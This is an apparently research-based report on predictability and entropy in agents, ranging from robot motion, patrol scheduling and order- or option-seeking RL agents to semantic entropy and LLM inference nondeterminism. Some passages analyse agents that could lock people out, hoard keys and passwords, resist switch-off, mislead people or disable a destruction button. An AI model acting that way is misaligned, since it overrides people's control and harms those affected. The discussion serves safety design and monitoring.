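| Agent | Highway: reward | Highway: speed | Highway: entropy rate | Roundabout: reward | Roundabout: speed | Roundabout: entropy rate |
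|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 17.5 | 6.51 | −0.37 | 22.5 | 3.09 | −0.55 |
| PPO | 18.9 | 5.62 | −0.88 | 29.3 | 2.80 | −0.23 |
| PARL, k = 0.1 | 21.1 | 5.11 | −1.43 | 28.9 | 2.65 | −0.28 |
| PARL, k = 0.5 | 21.0 | 5.06 | −1.51 | 18.0 | 3.75 | −2.13 |
| PARL, k = 1 | 20.9 | 5.05 | −1.51 | 16.8 | 3.79 | −2.21 |

On the highway, PARL agents slowed down and stopped overtaking. They earned less reward per step than PPO agents, but their runs lasted longer, about 30 steps instead of 24, so they earned more in total. The reward also varied less between runs.

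At the roundabout, agents with the two larger weights did the opposite. The roundabout was the main source of uncertainty, so they drove through it at a constant high speed to spend less time there. At a weight of 1, the average run was a third shorter than with PPO and the reward was 42% lower. The paper doesn't count collisions, but these results suggest that the agents crashed more often, in which case PARL made the car more dangerous as well as easier to predict.

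A PARL agent can also make its surroundings more orderly. In one grid task, a robot had to get past moving obstacles and could switch them off, which lowered its reward from 1 to 0.95. Agents trained with PPO tried to dodge the obstacles, while PARL agents consistently turned them off first. In another task, a short route crossed a slippery floor where the robot had a 35% chance of spinning in a random direction. PPO agents crossed it, while PARL agents took the longer dry path around it.

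The robot was sensible to avoid the slippery floor near lava. Switching off sources of unpredictability is more worrying, because people are a large source in most buildings. A robot that gives predictability a high weight and has access to the door locks could lower its entropy rate by keeping everyone out. Jarne Ornia and colleagues say they can't recommend minimising entropy rates for every application.

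### Policies that use little information

In *Robust Predictable Control*, Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) limit how many bits of information a policy uses. Their agent can save bits by predicting what it will see instead of looking, and by choosing states where decisions are easy. It earned up to five times as much reward as an agent with a standard information limit, and its policies were more robust.

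An agent that uses little information can still produce disordered outcomes. For example, it needs no observations to keep pressing a button that has unpredictable results. Orderly outcomes can also require a lot of information, as when an agent has to watch a pole constantly to keep it nearly still in a gusty wind.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues compared this method with a version of PARL built on SAC, training five agents at each setting. On HalfCheetah, PARL agents earned about 11,000 points with an entropy rate near zero, while the information-limited agents earned at most 6,000 with a rate of at least 2.5. On the hopper, PARL agents with a weight of 0.5 earned about as much as the information-limited agents and were far more predictable. With a weight of 1, they earned about 40% less. The researchers call the comparison qualitative because only the PARL agents were trained to lower the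 entropy rate.

### Motion that people expect and motion that shows its goal

The entropy rate measures predictability for an observer who already knows the robot's habits. A robot that always reaches for a cup in the same strange spiral has a low entropy rate, but a first-time visitor would not be able to predict the motion.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a robot's motion predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect, and legible if it lets an observer who doesn't know the goal infer it quickly and confidently. The two can conflict. If two objects are close together, a robot hand that moves straight towards one of them is predictable, but for much of the way an observer can't tell which one it is reaching for. A hand that swings wide makes its target obvious but takes a less predictable path.

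Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, model both judgements with a cost C, such as the length of the path. The observer expects cheap paths and gives each path a probability proportional to exp(−C). Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each goal G after the observer has seen part of the path:

P(G | path so far) ∝ P(path so far | G) P(G).

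For example, suppose two cups stand 10 cm apart, 40 cm in front of the robot's hand, which starts midway between them. The cost is 1 per centimetre, both cups are equally likely targets, and the observer assumes the hand will finish its reach by the shortest path. If the hand moves straight towards the right-hand cup, the observer is 77% sure of the target when it is halfway there. If the hand instead swings out to a point 10 cm right of centre and the same distance forward, the observer is 99% sure. The wide path is only 2.7 cm longer, but under this model it is about 7% as probable as the direct one.

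Trajectory entropy doesn't distinguish a predictable path from a legible one, since either has zero entropy if the robot always takes it. Motion is predictable when an observer who knows the goal has little uncertainty about the path, and legible when an observer who has seen the start of the path has little uncertainty about the goal. Both uncertainties are entropies of the observer's expectations, which may differ from the robot's actual behaviour.

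*Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found in user studies that people recognised a robot's goal more easily when the robot exaggerated its motion within set limits. Exaggeration beyond those limits confused people and made them less confident that they knew what the robot was doing. *Legible Robot Motion Planning* (Dragan, 2015) tested predictable and legible motion in a physical task that people and a robot did together. The results suggested that such motion improved performance, made the work more fluent and increased trust.

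### Why a guard should toss a weighted coin

A patrol has to deal with observers who want to do harm. Before August 2007, the police at Los Angeles International Airport ran one vehicle checkpoint a day and left it in place all day. According to Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues (2010), in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems*, the checkpoint moved between roads in a fixed, repeating sequence. Anyone who kept a list of dates and roads could work out where it would be next.

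Suppose a guard can protect one of two targets. A successful attack causes a loss of 2 at the first target and 1 at the second, and an attack on the guarded target fails. The attacker has watched long enough to learn how often the guard stands at each. If the guard protects the first target with probability p, the expected loss is 2(1 − p) from an attack on the first and p from an attack on the second. The attacker picks the target with the higher expected loss, so the guard does best by making the two losses equal. This happens at p = 2/3, where the expected loss is 2/3.

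| Guard's rule | Action entropy (bits) | Loss if the attacker knows the odds | Loss if the attacker also knows today's post |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always at the first target | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always at the second target | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Fair coin | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| First target two times in three | 0.92 | 0.67 | 1.33 |

The fair coin is the most random rule, but it does no better than the best fixed post because it leaves the valuable target unguarded half the time. The weighted coin reduces the loss by a third, but only while the attacker doesn't know that day's result. If the result leaks, the guard would have done better to stay at the valuable target every day.

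The guard also needs to choose the target at random each day, independently of earlier days. A fixed rota of two days at the first target and one at the second has the right proportions, but its entropy rate is zero. An attacker who has worked out the rota can wait for the third day and attack the unguarded first target, doing damage worth 2.

Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower responds. Being observed can even help the leader. *Deployed ARMOR Protection* (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008) gives an example in which the leader gets 2 points if neither side can commit in advance, but 3.5 if it publicly commits to choosing between its two moves by a fair coin toss, because the follower then does better by changing its reply.

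### Checkpoints and dogs at Los Angeles airport

Pita and colleagues built a program called ARMOR that chooses such odds for the airport. The police have used it since August 2007 to place road checkpoints and since November 2007 to assign dog patrols to terminals. It works as follows:

1. The police enter the number of checkpoints or dog teams and the time slots to fill.
2. For each type of attacker, the program builds a table of what the police and the attacker gain or lose from every combination of patrol and target. The values depend on the possible damage and the chance of catching the attacker, which is lower on busy roads.
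3. It calculates the odds that give the police the best expected result, assuming that each type of attacker knows the odds and responds in its own best interest.
4. It draws a schedule at random from those odds.
5. An officer reviews the schedule and can require or forbid particular checkpoints.

In the paper's example, the police have two checkpoints for three roads, and roads A and B matter much more than C. The program might choose A and B with probability 70%, A and C with 15%, and B and C with 15%. The police then cover A and B each 85% of the time, and C 30% of the time.

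Overrides can make the schedule predictable again. If an officer forbids the checkpoint on C, the checkpoints must go on A and B, so an attacker who learns of the ban can drive in by C without risk. ARMOR warns officers when they forbid a very likely combination or force a very unlikely one, but leaves the decision to them. Taylor and colleagues report that in practice officers didn't change the recommended schedules.

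The largest reported benefit was calculated with ARMOR's own game model. On one Friday, three dog teams assigned with ARMOR's odds scored 1.37, while six teams assigned uniformly at random scored −1.47. The model had chosen ARMOR's odds as the best available, so they could not have scored worse than uniform assignment with the same number of teams. The useful finding is the size of the margin, which depends on payoffs that experts estimated. Taylor and colleagues report that quadrupling the police's losses from successful attacks left the odds unchanged with one or three checkpoints and changed them only slightly with two.

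Experiments with people provide more independent evidence. Paid volunteers played a game in which they tried to steal treasure from pirates who guarded it on different schedules. The volunteers' knowledge of the pirates' odds ranged from none to perfect. ARMOR's odds protected the treasure better than uniform ones in every condition, often by a large margin.

The evidence from the airport is weaker. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 guns in one vehicle. But nobody ran the old schedule at the same time for comparison, and a larger budget had also allowed the police to run several checkpoints at once. Taylor and colleagues also point out that deterrence is generally impossible to measure directly, because nobody can count the attacks that didn't happen.

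### Making a whole route hard to guess

A patrolling robot can't jump between distant posts, so its whole route has to be hard to guess. Savas and colleagues choose the policy with the highest trajectory entropy among those that complete a given task. *Entropy Maximization for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2021) adds an entropy bonus to the reward, which is PARL's objective with the sign of the entropy term reversed. It also proves that a robot with a partial view of its surroundings can't achieve more trajectory entropy than one with a full view.

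PARL's shortcut doesn't work for these problems. An agent that maximised the randomness of its environment would look for slippery floors, but it would get no reward for choosing its direction at random at junctions, which an unpredictable patrol has to do.

Maximising entropy alone also ignores what the targets are worth. In the two-target example, it gives the fair coin. *Markov Chain-Based Stochastic Strategies for Robotic Surveillance* (2020) avoids this by first fixing the share of time that the robot spends at each location and then maximising the entropy rate. If the shares are 2/3 and 1/3 and the robot can move freely between the two targets, it tosses the weighted coin before each move. In an example on a three-by-three grid, the best patrol has an entropy rate of 1.27 nats, about as uncertain as an even choice among 3.6 next locations. The entropy rate measures how hard the route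 is to guess, but not how many intruders the robot would catch.

### Public odds and a private draw

ARMOR has appeared on television and in national newspapers, but Taylor and colleagues write that knowing about the system doesn't make it less effective. ARMOR calculates the odds on the assumption that attackers know them, so only the result of each random draw has to stay secret.

An overseer who knows the odds behind a random patrol can check whether the guard is following them. If the odds are two in three, the guard should be at the first target on about 600 of 900 shifts, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the overseer counts only 450, the guard isn't following the policy. An intruder may know the odds too, but can't correctly guess the guard's next post more than two times in three on average.

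Such a check takes time. Pita and colleagues published how often ARMOR used each of five checkpoints during the same shift in two successive weeks. The percentages fit 21 placements a week, with counts of 7, 1, 7, 0 and 6 in the first week and 4, 5, 5, 3 and 4 in the second. They present these figures as evidence that the program doesn't choose uniformly, but the second week looks much like a uniform draw. A supervisor who needs to know where the guards will be tonight has to see the schedule. The path then has no entropy for the supervisor, although it is as uncertain as before for everyone else.

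A nurse in a corridor needs to know which way the robot will turn now, and knowing the long-run odds doesn't help with that. If the robot is also on patrol, any movement that shows the nurse where it is heading also shows an intruder. As one compromise, the robot could signal only its next few metres, which is enough for someone in its way but of little use to an intruder deciding which floor to break into.

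## Agents rewarded only for order or only for open futures

A designer can make a delivery robot or a security guard more or less predictable at its job. Two research groups have instead trained agents that have no job. One agent is rewarded only for reaching familiar states, and the other only for unlikely actions and events. Both learn to stay alive, though neither is rewarded directly for survival.

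### Reward for familiar states

Berseth, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *SMiRL*, reward an agent for reaching states like those it has already seen in the current run. The name stands for surprise minimizing reinforcement learning. The agent learns as follows:

1. It starts each run with an empty record of past states.
2. It chooses an action based on the current state, a summary of the record, and the time.
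3. It receives the reward ln p(s) for the new state s, where p is a probability model fitted to the record so far.
4. It adds s to the record and refits the model.
5. After several runs, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy.

The agent needs the summary in step 2 because the reward for a state increases the more often the agent has visited it. Without the summary, the reward for a state would change for no reason the agent could observe.

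This reward lowers state-visitation entropy within a run. Suppose the model assigns each room in a ring of eight a probability of (visits + 1)/(steps + 8). After eight steps in one room, the agent receives ln(9/16), or −0.58 nats, for staying there. An agent that has visited each of the eight rooms once receives ln(1/8), or −2.08 nats, wherever it goes next. PARL penalizes only unpredictable paths, so it would penalize neither agent.

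In Tetris, falling blocks fill the board unless the player completes rows to clear them. Nearly empty boards vary much less than full ones, so an agent rewarded only for order can keep its surroundings familiar by clearing rows. After 3,000 rounds of training, it played almost perfectly, as well as an agent trained on the game's own penalty for losing. Agents rewarded for novelty built increasingly varied piles of blocks and played worse over time.

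In two scenarios from the video game Doom, the agent learned to avoid enemies' fireballs. Berseth and colleagues also trained a simulated humanoid to keep its balance. When it started sliding towards a cliff, it learned to brace itself at the edge. It also learned to stay on a pedestal while random forces and thrown objects hit it. Novelty-seeking agents jumped off both the cliff and the pedestal.

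The agent can accept surprise now to avoid more of it later. In one maze, where enemies chased it, the agent had to find doors that moved between runs to reach a safe room. It didn't explore enough to find the room on its own, but it learned to search for the doors when given a bonus for reaching rarely visited states.

### Reward for unlikely actions and events

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose the opposite reward, which they call the maximum occupancy principle. Their agent maximises the expected value of

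Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S'|sₜ,aₜ)].

The first term is action entropy, and the second is the world's noise after the action. The weights α and β set how much each counts, and γ is the discount factor.

They derive entropy from three conditions on C(p), the amount an agent gains by following a path of probability p. Unlikely paths must be worth more than likely ones, C must be smooth, and the expected gain from a path must equal the sum of the expected gains from its parts. C(p) = 1 − p, for example, fails the last condition. An agent would gain 1/2 from one coin toss, so it should gain 1 from two, but each sequence of two tosses has probability 1/4 and yields only 3/4. The logarithm satisfies it because ln(pq) = ln p + ln q. The researchers prove that only −ln p, up to the choice of weights, meets all three conditions, and the average of −ln p is entropy.

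They compared this agent with agents rewarded for food or survival:

| World | Occupancy agent | Comparison agent |
|---|---|---|
| Four rooms with food in the corners, where every step uses energy | Roams through all four rooms and heads straight for food when its energy is low | Stays near one food source most of the time |
| A mouse, a cat and one food source | Lures the cat around an obstacle in either direction about equally often, then eats | Goes clockwise up to 90% of the time |
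| A cart that must keep a pole within 36 degrees of upright | Swings the pole from side to side as if dancing | Holds the pole nearly upright |
| A four-legged robot that must not fall | Walks, jumps and spins | Stays close to where it started |

Most of these agents earned reward for action entropy only, with β at zero. The researchers had the comparison agents take just enough random actions to live about as long as the occupancy agent. The experiments therefore show that the occupancy agent behaves more variedly for the same lifespan, not that it is safer. The comparison agents would probably have lived longer without the added randomness.

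### Why both agents stay alive

An occupancy agent avoids death because a dead agent has only one action, staying dead, and receives no further reward. An agent that can always choose among nine moves receives up to ln 9, or about 2.2 nats, per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, this adds up to as much as 220 nats, so the agent will almost never take an action that is certain to kill it.

The agent will still take small risks. A one-in-a-thousand chance of death lowers its expected reward by about 0.22 nats, about as much as it gains from having five equally good actions instead of four for a single step. This may help explain why the mouse teases the cat and why the cart sometimes goes near the edge of its track.

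SMiRL's agent survives for a less dependable reason. Its worlds are unstable, so it must keep acting to stay in familiar states. But if death led to a blank screen that never changed, that screen would soon become the most familiar state. If death ended the run instead, the agent could limit its losses by dying early, because its reward, ln p, is never positive when the set of states is finite. Whether the agent avoids death therefore depends on what, if anything, the designer has it observe afterwards.

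### Dull corners and unlimited options

An order-seeking agent can earn its reward by doing very little in an environment that is already quiet. Berseth and colleagues acknowledge this and measure how much it matters in different games. In Tetris, a novelty-seeking agent raised entropy by only 1.5 compared with a random agent, while the order-seeking agent, SMiRL, lowered it by 11.9. In the video game Berzerk, the novelty-seeking agent raised entropy by 17.2 and SMiRL lowered it by only 2.9. Berseth and colleagues expected SMiRL to learn useful skills in games like Tetris but to do poorly in most Atari games, including Berzerk.

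In a noisy world, an agent rewarded only for order can hide from the noise or remove its source. Berseth and colleagues give the example of a robot that hides from changing weather by building a shelter. They also report that their agent learned to shoot enemies in Doom. Shooting enemies is right in that game, but the reward doesn't distinguish an enemy from a bystander who keeps moving about. A household robot with this reward might score highest if the children never left their rooms.

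Designers can reduce this danger by adding a reward for order to the reward for a task. When Berseth and colleagues added the SMiRL reward to a reward for walking, the humanoid learned faster and fell less. *Adapting Surprise Minimizing Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Transactive Control* (2021) did the same in simulated energy pricing, and energy use became steadier. Designers can also start the agent's record of states with examples of the states they want. In Tetris, this made the agent reproduce a given pattern of blocks.

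The occupancy agent has the opposite problem, because more options always increase its reward. Doubling the number of available actions adds 0.69 nats per step, whether it starts with ten or ten thousand. At a discount factor of 0.99, keeping the extra actions indefinitely is worth 69 nats. The agent therefore has a reason to collect keys, passwords and tools that it has no plan to use, and to stop people from switching it off. The simulations couldn't show this hoarding because the agents had few actions to gain and a limited store of energy.

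With a positive β, the agent also earns reward for noise. In one experiment, the agent could open or close a fence confining a pet that moved at random in the same space. With β at zero, the fence was open about half the time, because opening and closing it were just two more actions. With β equal to α, the agent left it open almost all the time. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues call this a basic form of altruism, but the agent would not have favored an open fence if the pet had always taken the same path.

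The same reward drew the cart to the half of its track where the controls sometimes failed. As β rose, the cart spent more time there, and in some settings its life expectancy fell significantly. In another experiment, where only one room was noisy, a robot tended to linger in that room. A robot that gave more weight to the future spent less time there because it couldn't reliably get food in the noisy room.

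Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show that if the agent minimises KL divergence from a default policy instead of maximising action entropy, it no longer prefers states with many actions. They see this as a defect because they want the agent to occupy as many paths as possible, though a safety designer might welcome it. With β at zero, however, such an agent would do best by copying the default policy exactly, so it would have no reason of its own to stay alive.

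### A hub that is both a refuge and a danger

The value of a state to the occupancy agent is

V(s) = α ln Σ exp([β n(s,a) + γ E V(s')]/α),

where the sum runs over actions, n(s,a) is the world's noise after action a, and E V(s') is the expected value of the next state. If α, β and γ are all 1, this becomes

V(s) = ln Σ exp[n(s,a) + E V(s')].

Dima and colleagues use this same formula for disordering potential, which counts the agent's own choices along with the states. They use it to mark states that an agent should avoid, while the occupancy agent seeks those states out.

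In a deterministic world the noise is zero, so β makes no difference and the value equals the soft value with no task reward. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues trained their four-legged robot using soft actor-critic with all rewards set to zero.

For example, an agent might choose between a closet with one exit, a hub with four exits, and a slippery hall where its only action sends it to one of eight places at random. The run ends after it leaves the room. The table shows how often it would choose each room:

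| Rule | Closet | Hub | Slippery hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occupancy, actions and noise weighted equally | 8% | 31% | 62% |
| Occupancy, actions only | 17% | 67% | 17% |
| Dima and colleagues' soft safety rule, with β = 1 | 73% | 18% | 9% |

The hub can be a refuge or a danger, depending on where trouble is likely to come from. If it comes from outside, exits help the agent escape. Agents trained for action entropy avoid cliffs for the same reason: they keep their options open. If the trouble may come from the agent itself, through a fault or a bad goal, each exit is another way for things to go wrong. Many designers worry about both, and they could let the agent keep plenty of ways to move its own body but few ways to affect everything else.

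Two related ideas, causal entropic forces and empowerment, rank the hall and the hub in opposite orders. Causal entropic forces, which Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013, push a simulated system towards states with more possible future paths. Random outcomes count as paths too, so the hall, with eight, would attract the system more than the hub, with four. In one of their simulations, this was enough to make a cart balance a pole upright. Empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in a 2005 paper, is the largest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows. In the terms used earlier, it is the most action randomness that can affect the outcome. The hub has 2 bits of empowerment, and the hall has none because the agent can't influence where it ends up.

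Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues also tested agents that sought empowerment. In the four rooms, the agent went back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. With the cart, it kept the pole close to upright, where small pushes have the most varied effects. An agent rewarded for having many options may therefore behave very predictably, because it stays where many options are available without using most of them.

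An agent's empowerment also seems to reflect its ability. MATS, a research training programme, describes a method for estimating the empowerment of language-model agents from their text, and reports that the estimates correlate strongly with task performance. The estimates may help with monitoring, but simply penalising empowerment would probably make an agent less useful.

### Orderly outcomes as a warning sign

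An agent that is good at getting what it wants can make the world very orderly without being rewarded for order. Alex Flint's essay *The ground of optimization* defines an optimizing system as one that tends to move from a broad range of starting points towards a small set of target states, even if something disturbs it on the way. For example, if someone removes a few walls from a building site overnight, the builders put them back and still finish the house.

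By this account, a more powerful agent produces the same few results from a wider range of situations. If its goal is wrong, those results will be bad but highly predictable. A designer who took low outcome entropy as a sign of safety would therefore approve of a powerful agent with the wrong goal, the kind that should cause the most concern.

John Wentworth (2021), in *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, puts a similar idea in mathematical form. Any set of preferences over finitely many states can be written as a probability model M that gives preferred states a higher probability. Maximising expected utility is then the same as minimising the average number of bits needed to describe the outcome X with a code designed for M. If P is the actual distribution of outcomes, this number is

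H(X) + KL(P‖M).

The agent seems to have two aims, to make the world predictable and to make it resemble M. SMiRL's reward has the same form, but its model keeps adjusting to what the agent has been doing. If the model fits well, the KL divergence is close to zero and only the entropy is left, so any kind of order earns a high reward.

The formula doesn't show that a maximiser lowers entropy, because the two terms can cancel. Suppose a library robot thinks there are 1,024 equally good ways to shelve a box of books, and that leaving them in the box is bad. Let M give the bad state a probability of one in 2²⁰ (about one in a million) and divide the rest equally among the 1,024 good states.

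| Outcome | Entropy (bits) | KL divergence (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The books stay in the box | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| The robot always shelves them in the same good order | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The robot picks one of the good orders at random | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The robot that shelves at random does as well as possible by its own standards, although it has raised outcome entropy from 0 to 10 bits. Optimisation narrows the outcomes to those the agent considers good, but there may be many of them. The occupancy agent is an extreme case because its goal, which it pursues competently, is variety itself. It narrows the outcomes to those in which it stays alive.

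A measure that starts from one known state, as trajectory entropy and disordering potential do, can't distinguish a machine that steers towards a target from one that only follows a fixed path. If a ball is equally likely to start in any of 16 places, there are 4 bits of uncertainty about its position. In a valley, the ball always rolls to the bottom, so that uncertainty disappears. On a conveyor belt that moves everything one place along a loop, all 4 bits remain. But trajectory entropy from a known starting place is zero in both cases.

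Even narrowing many starting points to a few outcomes isn't necessarily dangerous, since a ball rolling to the bottom of a valley does the same. Dovetail, a research group that studies the foundations of agency, says that some optimization is dangerous but not all of it is. Flint's essay suggests telling the cases apart by putting a barrier in the ball's way. A ball rolling on its own stops there, while a capable robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom will lift it over. The two cases also differ in how easily the target can be changed. Altering a few memory registers might give the robot a different destination, but no such small change would redirect the rolling ball.

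Low outcome entropy is a poor warning sign by itself but a useful one when it persists despite interference. A tester could start a cleaning robot in a hundred different homes, disturb it, and check which outcomes stay the same. Clean floors in every home would be good news. If the doors were also locked in every home, and the robot kept relocking them after the tester opened them, that would be cause for concern.

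### Whose options count

An agent that seeks options for itself may take them from people. Several researchers therefore have the agent increase people's options instead, which lets it help without guessing what anyone wants. The leader of the SatisfIA project takes this approach, using a new measure of human power, in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) and a revised version, *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026).

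For each goal g that a person might have, let C(g) be the probability that they would reach it if they tried, with later success counting for less. The person's power in bits is

I = log₂ Σ C(g)^ζ,

where the sum runs over possible goals and ζ is greater than 1. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2. A person who can choose between two doors that lead to different rooms has 1 bit of power. If each door instead leads to one of two rooms at random, the person can reach any of four rooms with probability 1/2, and the power is log₂(4 × 1/4), or zero. The occupancy agent with equal weights would value the first pair of doors at 1 bit and the second at 2. Both measures reward having choices, but noise counts against human power and in favour of occupancy.

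An assistant that increases one person's options can reduce someone else's. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) trained assistants to increase a user's empowerment in small grid worlds that also contained a bystander. The assistants could move boxes that blocked people's way. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the conditions, the bystander ended up with less empowerment than under a reference assistant, such as one that acts at random. The rate depended heavily on the assistant's objective, even with the same layouts. More capable assistants didn't always do more harm.

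Heitzig and Potham count everyone, and give most weight to those with the least power:

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI),

where the sum runs over people. With ξ = 1, two people with 3 bits each give a total of 2. If one has 1 bit and the other has 10, the total is only about 1. No gain to one person with 1 bit can make up for taking another person's last bit.

Under this formula, if a third person with 3 bits joins the first two, the total falls from 2 to 1.4, though nobody has lost anything. An agent that could influence how many people there are would therefore have a reason to prevent births. Heitzig and Potham say that questions of population ethics are likely to arise in very large settings, and this seems to be one.

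The agent tries to increase a long-term version of this total. Because the measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, the agent chooses actions randomly, giving higher probability to those that score better, rather than always taking the one that scores best.

They work out what such an agent would do in several simple situations. When it decides how many options to offer a person, the best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how reliably the person chooses. If b = 3, the person is 20 times as likely to pick the option they want as any particular other one, and an agent with ζ = 2 offers 19 options. Limiting the number of options is supposed to avoid overwhelming people, but with 19 the person would get what they want only 53% of the time, compared with 83% with five. The agent would offer five if ζ were 5. The suggested value of 2 therefore seems too low for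 choices where mistakes are costly.

The agent also asks people to confirm their orders. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time and each step of delay is discounted by 1%, their discounted chance of getting what they want is 0.89 if the agent obeys at once, 0.964 if it asks once, and 0.958 if it asks twice, so it asks once. It also makes binding promises about how it will respond to orders, because people can plan better and have more options when they know what it will do.

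The only experiment in the two papers is small. A simulated person stood behind a locked door in a grid world, and the robot didn't know where the person wanted to go. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and step out of the way. Heitzig and Potham plan to develop methods for larger worlds and say tests with real people are still needed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports large-scale evidence that real conversations with current AI assistants can disempower their users, and warns that training for short-term satisfaction may encourage this.

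The analysis also predicts some behaviour that people may not want. The agent may mislead people about each other if the false beliefs help them coordinate. It usually leaves its pause button working, unless it expects people to use the button too often or to lose too much while it is paused. But in most of the cases studied, it disables a button that would destroy it, because people would permanently lose its help, and this reason becomes stronger the more they depend on it.

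Heitzig and Potham suggest making the agent assume that it may at any time start acting at random, or even trying to reduce human power. It would then have a reason to make sure people can manage without it.

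## Language-model agents whose results differ from run to run

Many AI agents are language models, and chance plays a part in almost everything they do. A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one according to those probabilities. Developers let the model act by connecting it to tools such as a web browser, a file editor or a payment system. The model writes a command, a program carries it out, and the result is added to the text that the model continues from.

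Two people who give a language-model agent the same task may get different results. These may differ only in the wording of a reply, or in something more consequential, such as the balance of a bank account.

### From the next token to the final state

In *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning*, Petrenko, Lipkin and colleagues (2026) describe a language model as a Markov decision process. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. Writing a token just adds it to the text, so randomness from the environment enters only through the tools.

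The sampler has a temperature T, which the developer sets during use. If the model gives token v the score l(v), the sampler draws it with probability

P(v) ∝ exp(l(v)/T).

At T = 1 it uses the model's own probabilities, and as T approaches zero it always takes the most likely token. The two quantities in this report then become four:

- Token entropy is the uncertainty about the next token, given the text so far. This is action entropy.
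- Semantic entropy is the uncertainty about the meaning of a finished answer.
- Path entropy is the uncertainty about the sequence of tool calls.
- Final-state entropy is the uncertainty about the files, accounts and other records after the run.

For example, an agent might have to refund a $40 ticket. In half of its runs it checks the customer's identity and then looks up the booking, and in the other half it looks up the booking first. It then refunds $40 in 95% of runs and $400 in the other 5%, and finishes with one of eight equally likely messages that all mean the same thing. The message has 3 bits of entropy in its wording and none in its meaning. The order of the first two steps has 1 bit, and the refund amount has 0.29 bits, though only the variation in the refund amount can cost anybody money.

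### Different words with one meaning

Asked for the capital of France, a model may answer "Paris", "It's Paris" or "France's capital Paris". If these are equally likely, the wording has 1.58 bits of entropy although the meaning never changes. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, measure the variation in meaning separately:

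1. The model answers the same question several times, ten in most of their tests.
2. A program checks whether each answer implies the others.
3. Answers that imply each other go into the same group.
4. The semantic entropy is the entropy of the group that an answer falls into.

Since the wording of an answer settles its meaning,

H(wording) = H(meaning) + H(wording | meaning),

and the last term is variation in phrasing alone.

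A tiny difference in wording can also change the meaning of an answer. Asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, a model sometimes gave the correct answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes KRAS G12D. If it chose C and D equally often and the other 19 tokens of its sentence were certain, the average token entropy would be 0.05 bits, but the semantic entropy would be 1 bit.

Farquhar and colleagues use the term "confabulation" for a wrong answer that changes arbitrarily from one try to the next. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* says a common explanation is that training rewards fluent answers more than admissions of ignorance. Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy, which measures variation in the meaning of answers rather than their wording. Across 30 combinations of tasks and models, it was higher for a randomly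 chosen wrong answer than for a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for ordinary entropy. The models tested are now several generations old, but the distinction between wording and meaning doesn't depend on them.

The method can't detect an error that the model makes every time. A model that has learned a popular misconception will repeat it in all ten answers, so the semantic entropy will be zero. The grouping can also be too strict. One model was asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service, and it answered "1998" in some tries and "1 October 1998" in others. The program put these in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

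Longer texts can vary from run to run in the order of their facts without any uncertainty about the facts themselves. When the researchers had GPT-4 rewrite single sentences of a biography, one version might cover the person's family and the next the person's career. The researchers therefore split each biography into separate claims and measured the entropy of the answers to a question about each one. An agent's tool calls can likewise vary in order without any uncertainty about the result.

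### Why temperature zero doesn't guarantee identical runs

At a temperature of zero the sampler adds no randomness, yet the same request can still produce different text. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces this to the way servers add up numbers:

1. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, but starting with the subtraction gives 0.1.
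2. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, whose size depends on how busy the server is.
3. The routines that do the model's arithmetic add numbers in a different order for different batch sizes, because this makes better use of the hardware.
4. The probabilities therefore shift slightly. If two tokens are almost tied, the shift can change which one comes first, and everything after it may change too.

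Thinking Machines shows that a server that receives exactly the same batch of requests again returns exactly the same text, so the unpredictable order in which parallel processors finish, which many engineers had blamed, isn't the main cause of differences between runs. For a single user, the other users' requests in the batch are effectively a random influence on the output.

In the company's test, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters answered the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and 8 with "New York City". That choice has 0.07 bits of entropy, but the entropy across the complete answers was between 3.7 and 6.3 bits.

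The company then replaced the arithmetic routines with ones that add in the same order whatever the batch size, and all 1,000 texts came out identical. With the new routines, a batch of requests to a smaller model took 42 seconds instead of 26. The fix makes the text repeatable as long as the input is the same, but an agent that reads a web page or a database may receive different input on a later run.

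### Five runs of the same task

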